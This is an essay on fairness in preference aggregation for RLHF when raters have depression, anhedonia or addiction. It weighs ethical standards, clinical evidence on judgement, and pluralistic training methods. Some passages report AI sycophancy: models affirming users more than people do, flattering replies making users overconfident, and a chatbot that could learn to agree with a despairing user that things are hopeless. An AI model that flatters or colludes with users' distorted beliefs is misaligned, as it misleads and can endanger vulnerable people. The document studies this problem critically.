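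A compromise is to give everyone the same total intensity and let each person's stronger preferences count for more. Whitfill and Slocum do something like this without discussing its ethics. They asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, and divided each rater's figures by their standard deviation. A rater whose feelings are all a quarter of the usual strength would have the same overall influence as anyone else, and would still have more influence over medical advice than over spelling.

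They justify the division with a theorem that multiplying utilities by a constant changes nothing. That is true for a single person's preferences, and they say they mean to model only the developer's. But when a developer combines several raters' preferences, dividing by a different number for each rater changes their relative influence, so it is a decision about how much each rater's feelings count. It has the same weakness as the zero–one rule, because a rater with nothing important at stake in any comparison gets as much total influence as one with a great deal at stake.

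### Extra weight for people who are worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view that gives people with severe depression a claim to more than equal influence. According to Parfit (1991), in *On giving priority to the worse off*, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. If people with severe anhedonia are worse off than most and a better answer would benefit them, that benefit should count for more than an equal benefit to someone else.

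Parfit's idea is that utility itself has diminishing moral importance, so a smaller gain in utility to someone badly off can matter more than a larger gain to someone well off. This differs from the familiar point, which utilitarians already accept, that a poor person gains more utility from a pound than a rich person does.

The effect of giving priority to the worse off depends on how quickly extra utility loses moral value as a person becomes better off. Suppose that moral value rises with the square root of a person's utility. The disabled person in Sen's case would then get an income of about 39 out of 100, which is more than the 20 they get when total utility is maximised but still less than half. An ordinary rater would have to be 16 times as well off as a rater with a quarter of the usual sensitivity before the same small benefit counted equally for both. Moderate priority would reduce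 the disadvantage of dulled feelings without removing it.

Giving priority to the worse off also requires knowing who they are, which comparisons between answers can't reveal. Harsanyi distinguishes between comparing differences in utility, which is necessary for adding utilities up, and comparing levels of utility, which is necessary for any rule that favours the worst off. Raters' choices depend only on differences, so a rater who finds every answer miserable can make the same choices as one who finds them all delightful.

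The same gap affects methods that estimate a separate reward for each rater. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, then combine the rewards by an explicit rule. If the rule favours whoever is worst off, the developer has to decide where each rater's scale starts, because this can't be inferred from the rater's choices.

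A developer could ask raters about their health or their lives, but would still have to interpret their replies. Someone might be badly off this month but fortunate over a lifetime, or fortunate overall but in urgent need of one thing. Low satisfaction with a model's answers can't replace this information. Sen complains that a rule concerned only with the least satisfied would give extra income to people who need champagne and caviar to feel as content as others do with a sandwich and beer. Nobody chooses anhedonia, so a rater who has it has a much better claim than the champagne drinker, but a developer who sees only low scores can't tell them apart.

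### Feelings and interests

The plausibility of all these views depends on whether what matters is how strongly people feel or what is at stake for them. If a patient who can't feel pain breaks a leg, a doctor who sets the bone less carefully because the patient doesn't mind is making a serious mistake. Sen cites the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who argued that moral judgements about a person's well-being rely on objective criteria and not on the strength of that person's preferences. Sen prefers a mixed view, in which pleasure counts but so does being hungry, cold or oppressed.

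Sen also imagines a disabled person who is as happy as everyone else, perhaps because of a cheerful temperament. Judged only by utility, this person is at no disadvantage, but they still have the disability. Likewise, a cheerful rater might not be bothered by bad advice about a tenancy dispute but could still lose their home by following it. Their interest in good advice is as great as anyone's, even if their preference between the answers is weak.

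Weighting by interests is also risky, because someone has to decide what people's interests are. A company could overrule a rater's preference by declaring that another answer was better for them. The risk is smaller if the rater still chooses the answer and the company uses interests only to decide how much that choice counts. In the tenancy dispute, the rater's choice would have full weight because the outcome could be serious.

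Most of what is at stake in jokes and poems is enjoyment, so a person who will always enjoy them less has less to lose. Giving that person less influence over the model's humour is defensible under summed utility, and any objection has to rest on equal say or priority. For advice about health, money or relationships, a dulled response to reward leaves most of the stakes unchanged. The fourth premise is much stronger for such advice, because even someone who wants people with more at stake to have more influence should object if raters count for less because their feelings are weaker.

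## When a mental illness is a reason to discount a judgement

Depression or addiction could change which answer a person prefers, as well as how strongly they prefer it. A rater who feels hopeless might reliably choose a bleak answer over an encouraging one, and pooling would count that choice as much as anyone else's. Someone who thinks the illness distorted the choice will want to count it less. Supporters of either summed utility or equal say could hold this view, because both standards are based on the assumption that a person's preferences are worth satisfying.

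### What the developer wants from the rater

Whether to discount the choice depends partly on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles raters can play: extending the designers' own judgement, giving evidence, and exercising authority.

Some raters extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. For example, OpenAI's researchers wrote that their 2022 InstructGPT project was aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants whose ratings agreed with theirs. Depression raises no special problem in this role, because the designers can overrule any rater who disagrees with them, ill or well. A rater with depression who predicts their choices accurately is as useful as any other.

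Raters can also give evidence about a fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct. A mental illness then matters only if it makes the rater less accurate on that question. The developer may instead want to know what a community thinks, such as which words people find offensive. People with depression belong to the community, so leaving them out would make the estimate less accurate, even if the illness had distorted their views.

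Authority is different because it doesn't depend on being right. Coyne compares raters in this role to a "mini-legislature" that settles questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as how a chatbot should handle political controversies. A rater has this authority only as a member of a random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow. Removing people with depression would weaken the group's claim to represent everyone outside it.

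| Role | What the choice is for | When illness is a reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Predicting what the designers would choose | If the rater predicts badly |
| Evidence about a fact | Finding the right answer | If the rater is less accurate on that question |
| Evidence about a community's views | Measuring what people think | Hardly ever, because the view itself is what the developer wants to measure |
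| Authority | Settling a question on behalf of the public | Only if the rater is unable to take part in the decision |

Developers seldom say which role they want raters to play. Coyne points out that OpenAI's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harmless the raters should use. The way a company selects raters can also conflict with the role it gives them. For example, raters no longer speak for the public if the company removes those who disagree with its staff.

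The case for discounting a rater's choice is strongest when the choice is used as evidence about a fact, such as whether a reply will help the person who reads it. Depression could plausibly make someone worse at judging this.

### Hopelessness and the reliability of what people report

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck argued that depression involves recurring errors in thinking, such as expecting the worst or concluding from one failure that everything will fail. Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) tested the first of these errors in *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*. They asked people how likely various good and bad events were to happen to them over the next month, then checked which did. People with severe symptoms were too pessimistic, while people with few symptoms were too optimistic.

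A pessimistic rater with depression might see an encouraging reply as false and a bleak one as honest. But if raters without depression are too optimistic, they could make the opposite mistake, and removing the pessimists would then leave a pool that leaned towards false reassurance.

In *When AI Colludes* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2026), the psychiatrist Tahseen argues that developers should check whether preference data is clinically reliable. Psychiatrists use the word "collusion" when a clinician uncritically accepts a patient's unreliable account, whether or not the patient is being honest. Tahseen thinks something similar happens in AI training when nobody has assessed how reliable people's input is, training rewards the model for agreeing with it, and nothing else checks it.

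To show that users reward such agreement, Tahseen cites an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. However, people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had come to believe something false.

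This evidence is about users in general, not people with depression. Tahseen also cites a study of 11 models, which found that AI systems affirm users more often than other people do and that flattering replies make users more convinced they are right. If most people like agreement, removing raters with a diagnosis would barely reduce the problem.

Instead of removing them, Tahseen proposes a written scheme, drawn up with clinicians, that specifies when a reply should challenge a distorted account rather than affirm it. Developers would measure how well people applying the scheme agreed, and compare a model's behaviour before and after training on the results. Tahseen also wants official guidelines on trustworthy AI to require a reliability check for systems used in mental health, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether any of these measures would make models safer.

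The comparison with a clinic has limits too. Tahseen's examples include a patient who plays down psychotic symptoms to avoid detention and another who exaggerates distress to get a controlled drug. A paid rater comparing two replies to a stranger has neither motive. A clinician can ask relatives, watch the patient and read old notes, but a developer usually has only the rating.

### Desires that people disown, and desires they have scaled down

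People sometimes reject their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt thought that when the addict takes the drug anyway, they act against their own will. He contrasted this person with a willing addict, who is glad to want the drug and would try to restore the desire if it faded.

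The distinction matters for the rater with alcohol use disorder who is drawn to the story with the whisky. If this rater is trying to quit and wishes the story had no appeal, giving the choice less weight respects their own view of it. That reason doesn't apply to a rater who is content to drink, or to one in recovery who thinks the whisky story is better written. All three could have the same diagnosis and make the same choice, so the developer would have to ask them which desires they endorse.

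Their answers may not settle the matter, because an illness can affect what people think of their own desires. Someone with severe depression might want a kind reply and also feel that they don't deserve one. On Frankfurt's account, this person disowns the wish for kindness. Yet most people would say the guilt is the symptom and the wish for kindness is healthy.

People can also stop wanting what they cannot have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He argued that satisfying such preferences is a poor measure of how well off people are, because the preferences were shaped by a lack of opportunity. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a real case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met severely malnourished women in a village in southern India who had apparently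 felt no anger about their situation until they learned from a government programme that it could be different.

Long-term depression could have a similar effect. A man who has given up on friendship after years of illness might prefer a chatbot that never suggests seeing anyone. Training on that preference could produce a model that helps other people give up on friendship too.

But he may have good reasons for his preference, such as having tried several social groups and found them exhausting. Elster distinguished between the fox, whose desires change without his noticing, and people who deliberately adjust their aims to what is possible. A developer who sees only a single choice between two replies can't tell how the preference formed.

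### What a diagnosis leaves open

Doctors and courts already have to decide when an illness makes someone unable to choose for themselves. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires them to assume that an adult can decide unless there is evidence otherwise. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up or communicate a choice. Neither a diagnosis nor an unwise decision is enough to show this.

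Most people with depression pass tests of these abilities. In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study* (1995), Grisso and Appelbaum tested how well hospital patients could understand and reason about treatment. About a quarter of those with depression did poorly on at least one measure, compared with about one in eight patients with heart disease. A capacity test would probably exclude very few raters, because these patients were ill enough to be in hospital and comparing two chatbot replies is usually easier than weighing up a treatment.

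Capacity has only limited bearing on ratings, though. People who have capacity have the right to make their own decisions, including bad ones, because the results fall mainly on them. But a rater's choice affects other users. Someone able to decide about their own treatment can still be wrong about which reply would help a stranger.

Another objection is that discounting people's judgements because of a diagnosis wrongs them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice makes a listener believe someone less than they should. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017) argue in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* that people with mental disorders are especially vulnerable to it. Stereotypes portray them as irrational, and clinicians may trust test results and observations over what patients tell them. Coyne adds that excluding a group from judgements about facts can be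 an injustice of the same kind.

Doubting a person with depression isn't always prejudice. If a rater's predictions about which replies help people have repeatedly been wrong, a developer has a good reason to rely on them less. A score on a depression questionnaire is a much worse reason, because it is weak evidence of how accurate a particular person is on a particular question. This is consistent with Tahseen's description of good clinical practice, in which clinicians test a patient's account without starting from disbelief.

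Excluding people with depression would also lose information that other raters don't have. A reply that suggests a brisk walk may look helpful to most raters but sound like blame to someone who hasn't managed to get out of bed for three days. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, a philosophical tradition which holds that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. On that view, a rater's depression is sometimes a reason to trust their judgement more.

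### Whether depression makes people more realistic

Some psychologists have even argued that people with mild depression see the world more accurately than others. Alloy and Abramson (1979) reported the best-known evidence in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students*. In each round, a student chose whether to press a button, and then a green light came on or stayed off. Afterwards the student estimated how much control they had over the light.

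The true amount of control is the difference between how often the light comes on after a press and how often it comes on without one. In one version, it came on 75% of the time either way, so the students had no control. Students with depressive symptoms tended to realise this, whereas the others thought they had some control. The others also overestimated their control when the light won them money. Psychologists later called this effect depressive realism.

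Later research gives little support to depressive realism. Moore and Fresco (2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants in *Depressive realism*. On average, people with depression were too positive by 0.14 standard deviations and people without it by 0.29, and the overall advantage for people with depression was only 0.07. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the button task in a preregistered study of about 380 students and online workers. They found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to either the illusion of control or overconfidence.

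Because depressive realism failed to replicate, it is not a good reason to give raters with depression extra weight. But that failure does not show that their judgement is worse. In the 2022 study, people with more symptoms judged how much control they had about as well as anyone else. This is consistent with the pessimism that Strunk and colleagues found if depression mainly distorts how people see their own futures, rather than every judgement they make.

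### Asking patients or the public how bad an illness is

Health economists have long disagreed about a similar question. They compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply the time a person lives by the quality of that time. Full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0. The economists disagree about whether to ask people who have depression how much a year with it is worth on this scale, or to ask the public, most of whom can only imagine it.

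A common method is the time trade-off. A person imagines living for ten years in some state of ill health and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is seven, the state has a value of 0.7.

*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) collects the arguments from 82 articles on whether patients or the public should rate health states. Supporters of asking patients mostly argue that patients know what the illness is like. They add that healthy people focus on what an illness takes away and forget how well people adapt, for example by learning new skills or taking up different activities. Supporters of asking the public reply that patients may rate a bad state highly because they have got used to it. They also argue that patients have an interest in the result, and that taxpayers should have a say in how a health service spends their money.

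Better data about patients' lives could not settle the whole disagreement, because the two sides partly want different things from the people they ask. Those who argue that patients know best treat patients' answers as evidence, while those who make the argument about taxpayers give the public authority.

For physical illnesses, patients usually give higher values than the public does. Depression seems to be an exception. Papageorgiou, Vermeulen and colleagues (2015), in *Do individuals with and without depression value depression differently?*, asked 1,268 Dutch adults to value descriptions of depression. Questionnaire scores suggested that 200 of them were depressed.

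| Depression described | Value given by people with depression | Value given by people without | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.693 | 0.776 | 0.083 | 0.007 |
| Moderate | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Severe | 0.604 | 0.659 | 0.055 | 0.111 |

In one study, people with depression would give up about 3.1 of ten years to avoid mild depression, and people without it about 2.2. The differences for moderate and severe depression were not statistically significant, but both were larger than the 0.05 that the researchers consider meaningful, so the study doesn't show that the groups agree about those states. The results are evidence against the idea that people with depression generally underrate how bad it is because they have adapted to it.

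People with depression could have given mild depression a lower value because of knowledge or distorted thinking. Papageorgiou and colleagues tested whether dysfunctional attitudes, such as seeing any failure at work as proof of being a failure as a person, explained the difference between people with and without depression. They concluded that the attitudes did not, because they lowered the value of mild depression by a similar amount in both groups. This doesn't follow, because people with depression had more of these attitudes, so a similar effect could still lower their group's average by more. The researchers did not report whether the difference between the groups shrank after adjusting for attitudes, which would have been a better test. Distorted thinking could therefore still explain part of the difference.

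In the same figures, people with depression put mild and severe depression 0.089 apart, about a quarter less than the 0.117 for everyone else. *Discrepancy in rating health-related quality of life of depression*, a rating-scale study by Gerhards, Evers and colleagues, found a larger contrast. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that its mildest and worst states were 12.5 points apart on a 100-point scale for people without depression and 5.0 for people with severe depression. This looks like the smaller utility gap that could reduce raters' influence, but it need not come from dulled feeling. People who have had depression may simply know that even mild depression is bad.

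Sweden has the largest set of health values based on people's own experience. In *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013), about 45,000 people valued their own current health and reported any problems on EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Severe anxiety or depression lowered the value by 0.208, more than any other problem and over twice as much as severe pain (0.090).

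Overall, though, people who value their own health give much higher figures. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, notes that the Swedish figures give the worst state on the questionnaire a value of 0.34. The older UK figures, which came from the public, give that state −0.594 and put 84 of the 243 states below zero, meaning worse than being dead. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience, because the two countries used different methods and the sickest people are unlikely to return a postal survey. Even so, the public's figures imply that keeping some people alive does harm, although those people may want to live.

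Schneider accepts that patients might rate their lives too highly because they have lowered their expectations. But he argues that if someone finds their life worth living, it would be absurd to tell them they are mistaken and would be better off dead. This argument limits how far anyone can use adaptation to dismiss what people say about their own lives. It is less useful for smaller questions, such as whether a person would be happier with more friends.

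Official bodies differ on whose preferences to use. A US expert panel recommended using the public's preferences in 1996. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, and the Dutch Health Care Institute also use them, according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a study of back pain. Sweden's benefits agency prefers values from people who have the condition.

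NICE is still using the public's values but is updating them. The old values date from the early 1990s and may no longer reflect what people care about, according to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026 (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that the new values give relatively more weight to anxiety and depression.

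Replacing one set of public values with another can have large effects. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 past decisions. For non-cancer treatments that improve quality of life but do not extend life, the cost of each extra QALY rose by 61% on average. None of those treatments was for depression. In *Modular update* (2026), its assessment of the effects on equality, NICE accepts that the change could indirectly discriminate against some disabled people, but considers this justified because the new values are more accurate and apply to everyone.

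Developers could avoid choosing between patients and the public, as the Swedish researchers did. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* calls that choice a false dichotomy, since patients are members of the public, and separates the question of who gives the values from the question of which health state they value. The Swedish survey asked a broad sample of the public, but each person valued only their own current health. A developer could similarly recruit a broad group of raters and have each of them judge replies to problems they really face. Raters with depression would then judge the replies about depression, so no rater would have to imagine having it.

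### A user who prefers to hear that things are hopeless

Suppose a man with depression has been out of work for five months. He tells a chatbot that he will never find another job and that nothing will get better. Given two replies, he prefers the one that agrees his situation is hopeless to the one that tells him to stay positive because something will turn up.

His choice is good evidence about comfort, because only he knows how the replies felt, and the first one felt better, or at least less bad. But he might have chosen it only because the second sounded glib. The developer could find out by adding a third reply, which says that five months of rejections would wear anyone down but don't show that every future application will fail. If he prefers this one to the first, he mainly wanted the chatbot to take him seriously. If he still prefers the first, he probably finds it comforting to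 hear that things are hopeless.

The choice is much weaker evidence of whether a reply helps him, which depends on what happens next, such as whether he sleeps, talks to anyone or applies for another job. Depression may make him too pessimistic about these things, and people without depression also like replies that agree with them. Comparing how people are doing a week after each kind of reply would be better evidence. A mistake could be serious, because hopelessness is a risk factor for suicide.

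What he endorses on reflection may differ from what he chose. When he feels calmer, the developer could ask whether he would want the chatbot to answer that way next time. He might say that he had wanted agreement but wished he hadn't got it, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, or that it was the only reply that didn't talk down to him. If he is still ill, his reflection could be as pessimistic as his first choice, and if he has recovered, he may have forgotten how cheerful advice felt at the time. An opinion he held both during the illness and after it would be more convincing than one he held at only one of those times.

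If the developer records only that the rater found the first reply "better", training could lead the model to agree with other despairing people that things are hopeless. Discarding his rating would prevent this, but would also lose what he knows about how the cheerful reply felt. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate qualities and handling each differently. The developer could ask which reply was more comforting, give the rater's answer full weight, and use later outcomes to judge which reply helped. This would also work for a rater without depression who chose the hopeless reply, so the developer would not need to know anyone's diagnosis.

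## What pluralistic training methods do for raters with low reward sensitivity

Researchers have proposed many replacements for ordinary pooling, mostly to protect people with unusual tastes. The argument's fifth premise is that some change in training or recruitment would do better for raters with depression, anhedonia or addiction, but a method designed for unusual tastes might not help someone whose tastes are ordinary but weak.

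A good test is the earlier worked case in which 40% of raters prefer answer A by 2 and 60% prefer B by 0.5. When a developer pools their choices, A wins 58% of comparisons. A is also right under the summed-utility standard, but B is right under the equal-say standard. A method that gives people with weak preferences an equal say should therefore make B win.

| Method | Standard it serves | What the developer must know | Winner in the test case |
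|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | Neither exactly | Nothing about individual raters | A |
| Rescaling each rater's preferences | Close to equal say | How strong each rater's preferences usually are | B |
| PEBS | Neither; it aims to predict scores accurately | Who gave each score | A |
| Sign estimator | Summed utility | That tastes vary symmetrically | A |
| Training for the worst-off group | Priority for the worst off | Which group each rater is in, and where each group's scale starts | A, B or a mixture |
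| A separate model for each rater or group | Each person's own preferences | Enough answers from each person or group | A for some people, B for others |
| Asking how strong preferences are | Usually summed utility | Whether raters use the scale alike | A, if they do |

### Rescaling each rater's preferences

The most direct remedy is to estimate how strong each rater's preferences usually are and divide the strength of each of their preferences by that estimate, as Whitfill and Slocum did with the sums of money their raters named. In the test case, 40% of raters would then prefer A by 1 and 60% would prefer B by 1, so B would win.

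Rescaling does the reverse of reliability weighting, because it restores the influence of raters with weak preferences to 100%. Laboratory evidence on depression implies preference gaps roughly a fifth smaller than usual. For a rater with gaps that size, rescaling raises influence by only 13 percentage points over ordinary pooling.

But rescaling also amplifies indifference and carelessness. Suppose a developer asks someone who clicks at random to compare the same two answers ten times. About a third of the time, this person will pick the same answer at least seven times, which looks like a utility gap of 0.85 or more. Rescaling would turn that accident into a preference as strong as anyone else's. Collecting more comparisons could make such accidents rarer, but a rater who truly doesn't mind which joke a chatbot tells would still have as much influence over its jokes as anyone else.

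*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) applies rescaling at a later stage, when the language model learns from the scores its answers receive. It modifies GRPO, a common training algorithm in which the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the average score from each answer's score, divides by the spread of the scores, and makes answers with positive results more likely.

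If all the scores reflect one group's preferences, GRPO already cancels out that group's overall sensitivity, so scores of 0, 1 and 4 give the same results as scores of 0, 0.25 and 1. But it also gives a question whose answers barely differ in score as much weight as one whose answers differ widely. A modified version, P-GRPO, instead normalizes scores with the group's average and spread over all past questions. A group with low reward sensitivity therefore still gets full weight, while questions that hardly matter to the group get little.

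P-GRPO requires the developer to know which group each user belongs to. The model also has this information when it responds, so in the test case it could learn to give A to one group and B to the other. If a developer used the same rescaling to train one shared model without that information, the model would learn to give B to both groups.

### Adjusting for how raters use a scale

Some raters give almost everything between 60 and 70 out of 100, while others use the whole range. PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), which Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, introduced, starts from a reward model trained in the usual way and estimates how each rater converts its scores into points:

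rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise

The offset is how generous the rater is overall. The slope is how many points they add when an answer improves by one unit, so a rater with low reward sensitivity should have a low slope.

A slope estimated from a handful of answers is unreliable, so PEBS moves it towards the average:

final slope = k × own slope + (1 − k) × average slope, where k = τ² / (τ² + V)

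Here τ² is how much slopes truly vary between raters, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's slope. V shrinks as the rater gives more answers. PEBS treats offsets the same way.

Raj applied the method to PRISM, where each rater gave between 6 and 144 scores. For the raters with the least data, V was about four times τ², so k was only 0.2. Suppose the average slope is 10 and a rater with anhedonia has a slope of 2.5. With so little data, PEBS would give this rater a slope of 8.5, which is close to the average. With 24 times as many equally varied answers, k would rise to 0.86 and the slope would fall to about 3.6.

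Raters with few answers therefore look more typical than they are. This wouldn't necessarily reduce the influence of someone with weak feelings, since PEBS would treat them as caring more than they do. It is a bigger problem for people who respond to answers in an unusual way. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when extreme cases matter.

PEBS cannot make B win the test case. If a rater's slope is positive, the adjustment doesn't change which answer scores higher, and all but one of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a positive slope. The pooled reward model scores A higher, so with positive slopes PEBS would predict that even the 60% who prefer B will give A the higher score. The winner could change only if the developer relabeled the comparisons with the adjusted scores and then trained a new model.

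### Counting wrong predictions

Ordinary reward training penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. The sign estimator, which Aouad and colleagues developed to recover average utility, only counts whether each prediction was right. It looks for the scores u that minimise

the average of −(2Y − 1) × sign(u(first answer) − u(second answer))

where Y is 1 if the rater chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. Each correct prediction contributes −1 and each wrong one +1. Computers have trouble minimising a function that jumps between two values, so Aouad and colleagues replace the jump with a steep curve and make it steeper as training goes on.

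With only one pair of answers, the best prediction is whichever answer raters chose more often. The sign estimator therefore picks A in the test case, as pooling does. The two methods differ when one set of scores has to fit many pairs.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator ranks answers by average utility if tastes are symmetric, meaning that raters are as likely to value any answer a given amount above its average as the same amount below. Tastes in the test case aren't symmetric, because the average gap is 0.5 in favour of A, with 40% of raters 1.5 above it and 60% of them 1 below. The sign estimator still correctly chooses A, which has the higher average utility. In the earlier pool, where 30% preferred A by 4 and 70% preferred B by 1.5, it would choose B even though A has the higher average utility.

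Even where the assumption holds, the method would tend to reduce the influence of a rater with low sensitivity, as would other corrections that target average utility.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging a language model by how well it serves the least satisfied group of raters. The method first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in small steps, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the model to raise that reward.

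This is an extreme form of priority for the worst off, because gains to any other group don't count. As with any rule that favours the worst off, somebody has to decide where each group's scale starts, so it may not favour people with anhedonia, even though they are often badly off.

In the test case, that decision determines the winner. If B is worth 0 to both groups, then A is worth 2 to the first group and −0.5 to the second. The worse-off group gets −0.5 from A and 0 from B, so B wins. If each group's average is set to 0 instead, A is worth 1 to the first group and −0.25 to the second, while B is worth −1 and 0.25. The worse-off group then gets −0.25 from A and −1 from B, so A wins.

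A language model can also give A to some users and B to others at random, and MaxMin-RLHF allows such mixtures. The last column of the table shows the best mixture, ignoring the penalty for changing the model.

| Where the scale starts | Worst-off group's utility from A | Worst-off group's utility from B | Better single answer | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is worth 0 to both groups | −0.5 | 0 | B | Always B |
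| A is worth 0 to both groups | 0 | −2 | A | Always A |
| Each group's average is 0 | −0.25 | −1 | A | A half the time |
| Each group's worst answer is worth 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie | A 20% of the time |
| Each group's best answer is worth 0 | −0.5 | −2 | A | A 80% of the time |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain that developers can't ignore the choice of how to compare groups' rewards, because if one group's rewards are lower than another's for every answer, training will depend largely on the group with lower rewards. They list several existing fixes, such as subtracting each group's lowest reward, and add one based on what the starting model would write. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the penalty has a strength of 1, their fix leads to A about two-thirds of the time. They present these fixes as ways to make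 training stable and rewards comparable, but each fix also involves a judgement about which group is worse off.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) includes a lemma that would be good news for raters with low sensitivity. According to the lemma, the worst-off group is always the one with the flattest preferences, meaning the group that distinguishes least between answers. This can't be true in general, because adding 10 to all of that group's rewards would leave its preferences equally flat but could make it the best-off group.

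A related method, group-robust direct preference optimisation, avoids the question of where the scale starts. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes it as giving more weight in training to whichever demographic group's choices the model predicts worst. In the test case, the model would score A and B equally, because scoring either one higher would make its predictions worse for one of the groups.

However, the method treats unpredictable choices as a sign that the model serves a group badly. Even a perfect model's predictions would have an average error (log loss) of at least 0.66 for raters with gaps of 0.5, compared with 0.37 for raters with gaps of 2. Training would therefore keep giving extra weight to the first group, whether or not the model's answers suited it. A group that clicked at random would get even more weight, since its error could never fall below 0.69. To use the method for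 depression, a developer would also need to know which raters were depressed.

### A model for each person

All these methods can produce one model for everybody. Personalised methods instead give the 40% A and the 60% B, which satisfies both standards better than any single answer could.

Park and colleagues describe two ways to account for differences between raters. The first uses everyone's data to learn a shared set of features of answers, which might include warmth or detail. It then learns a short list of numbers for each rater that represents how much they care about each feature. The second sorts raters into clusters and gives each cluster its own reward model. Variational Preference Learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers a hidden summary of a person's preferences from their feedback.

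Low sensitivity makes a rater's preferences harder to learn, though it doesn't reduce the rater's influence over their own model. Suppose a developer asks a rater to compare the same two answers several times and takes the majority choice. For a 90% chance of identifying the preferred answer, a rater with a gap of 2 needs 3 independent comparisons and a rater with a gap of 0.5 needs 27. For a 99% chance, they need 7 and about 90. The rater with the weaker preference therefore has to make roughly ten times as many comparisons for the same result. With a gap of 1.6, which is closer to what the laboratory evidence suggests for depression, 9 comparisons are enough for 99%.

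Sharing information between raters reduces the number of comparisons each person has to make. But if the model has too little data about someone, it probably has to rely on other people's preferences. People with very weak preferences could then get answers that suit the average rater, even from a personalised system.

Recent methods try to learn from fewer examples. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automatically finds features that distinguish pairs of answers, such as the use of emojis, and describes them in plain language. It then estimates how much each rater cares about selected features. A developer could let people choose paragraphs over bullet points without letting the model adapt to their political views.

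A restriction like that might matter for the man who prefers to hear that his situation is hopeless, because a fully personalised chatbot could learn to keep telling him so. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) acknowledges risks such as psychological manipulation and people becoming locked into their current values. To address them, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which models adapt to individuals within safety rules that apply to everyone.

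Somebody still has to choose those rules and decide how a chatbot answers new users, for whom it has no data, and people who would rather not be tracked. Personalisation therefore leaves fewer decisions that depend on pooled ratings, but the disagreement between equal say and summed utility still applies to the shared defaults. A model fitted to a paid rater helps other people with anhedonia only if it can infer from their own feedback that they want similar answers.

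### Asking how strong a preference is

Developers could ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer instead of inferring it from their choices. Park and colleagues propose letting raters divide 100% between the answers according to how much they like each one. This gives more information than a single choice and doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula.

More information does not by itself change the winner. If raters in the test case reported percentages equal to their choice rates, 40% would give A 88% and the rest would give it 38%. The average would be 58%, the same as in pooling, so A would still win. The developer would need far fewer comparisons to find this out.

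Direct ratings also bring back differences in how people use scales. Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 100, and the 40% who prefer A give it 80 and B 40. If the others use the scale in the same way, a preference a quarter as strong might lead them to give B 55 and A 45. A then wins, with an average score of 59 against 49. But if the others feel the same way and always use the range from 40 to 80, however small the difference between answers, they will give B 80 and A 40, and B will win by 64 to 56.

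PEBS can measure how widely each rater spreads their scores, but it can't show why. A rater with a low slope may have dulled feelings, or may be cautious and avoid high and low numbers. Under summed utility, the developer should leave the scores alone in the first case and stretch them in the second. Telling the two apart would take other evidence, such as how the person rates things whose value to them is already known.

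Raters could also exaggerate. Park and colleagues point out that people who rate things online may give extreme scores to pull the total towards their own view. They design a system of costs that makes honesty the best strategy, but it assumes that everyone weighs these costs against the result in the same way. That assumption may be wrong if some raters respond less to money.

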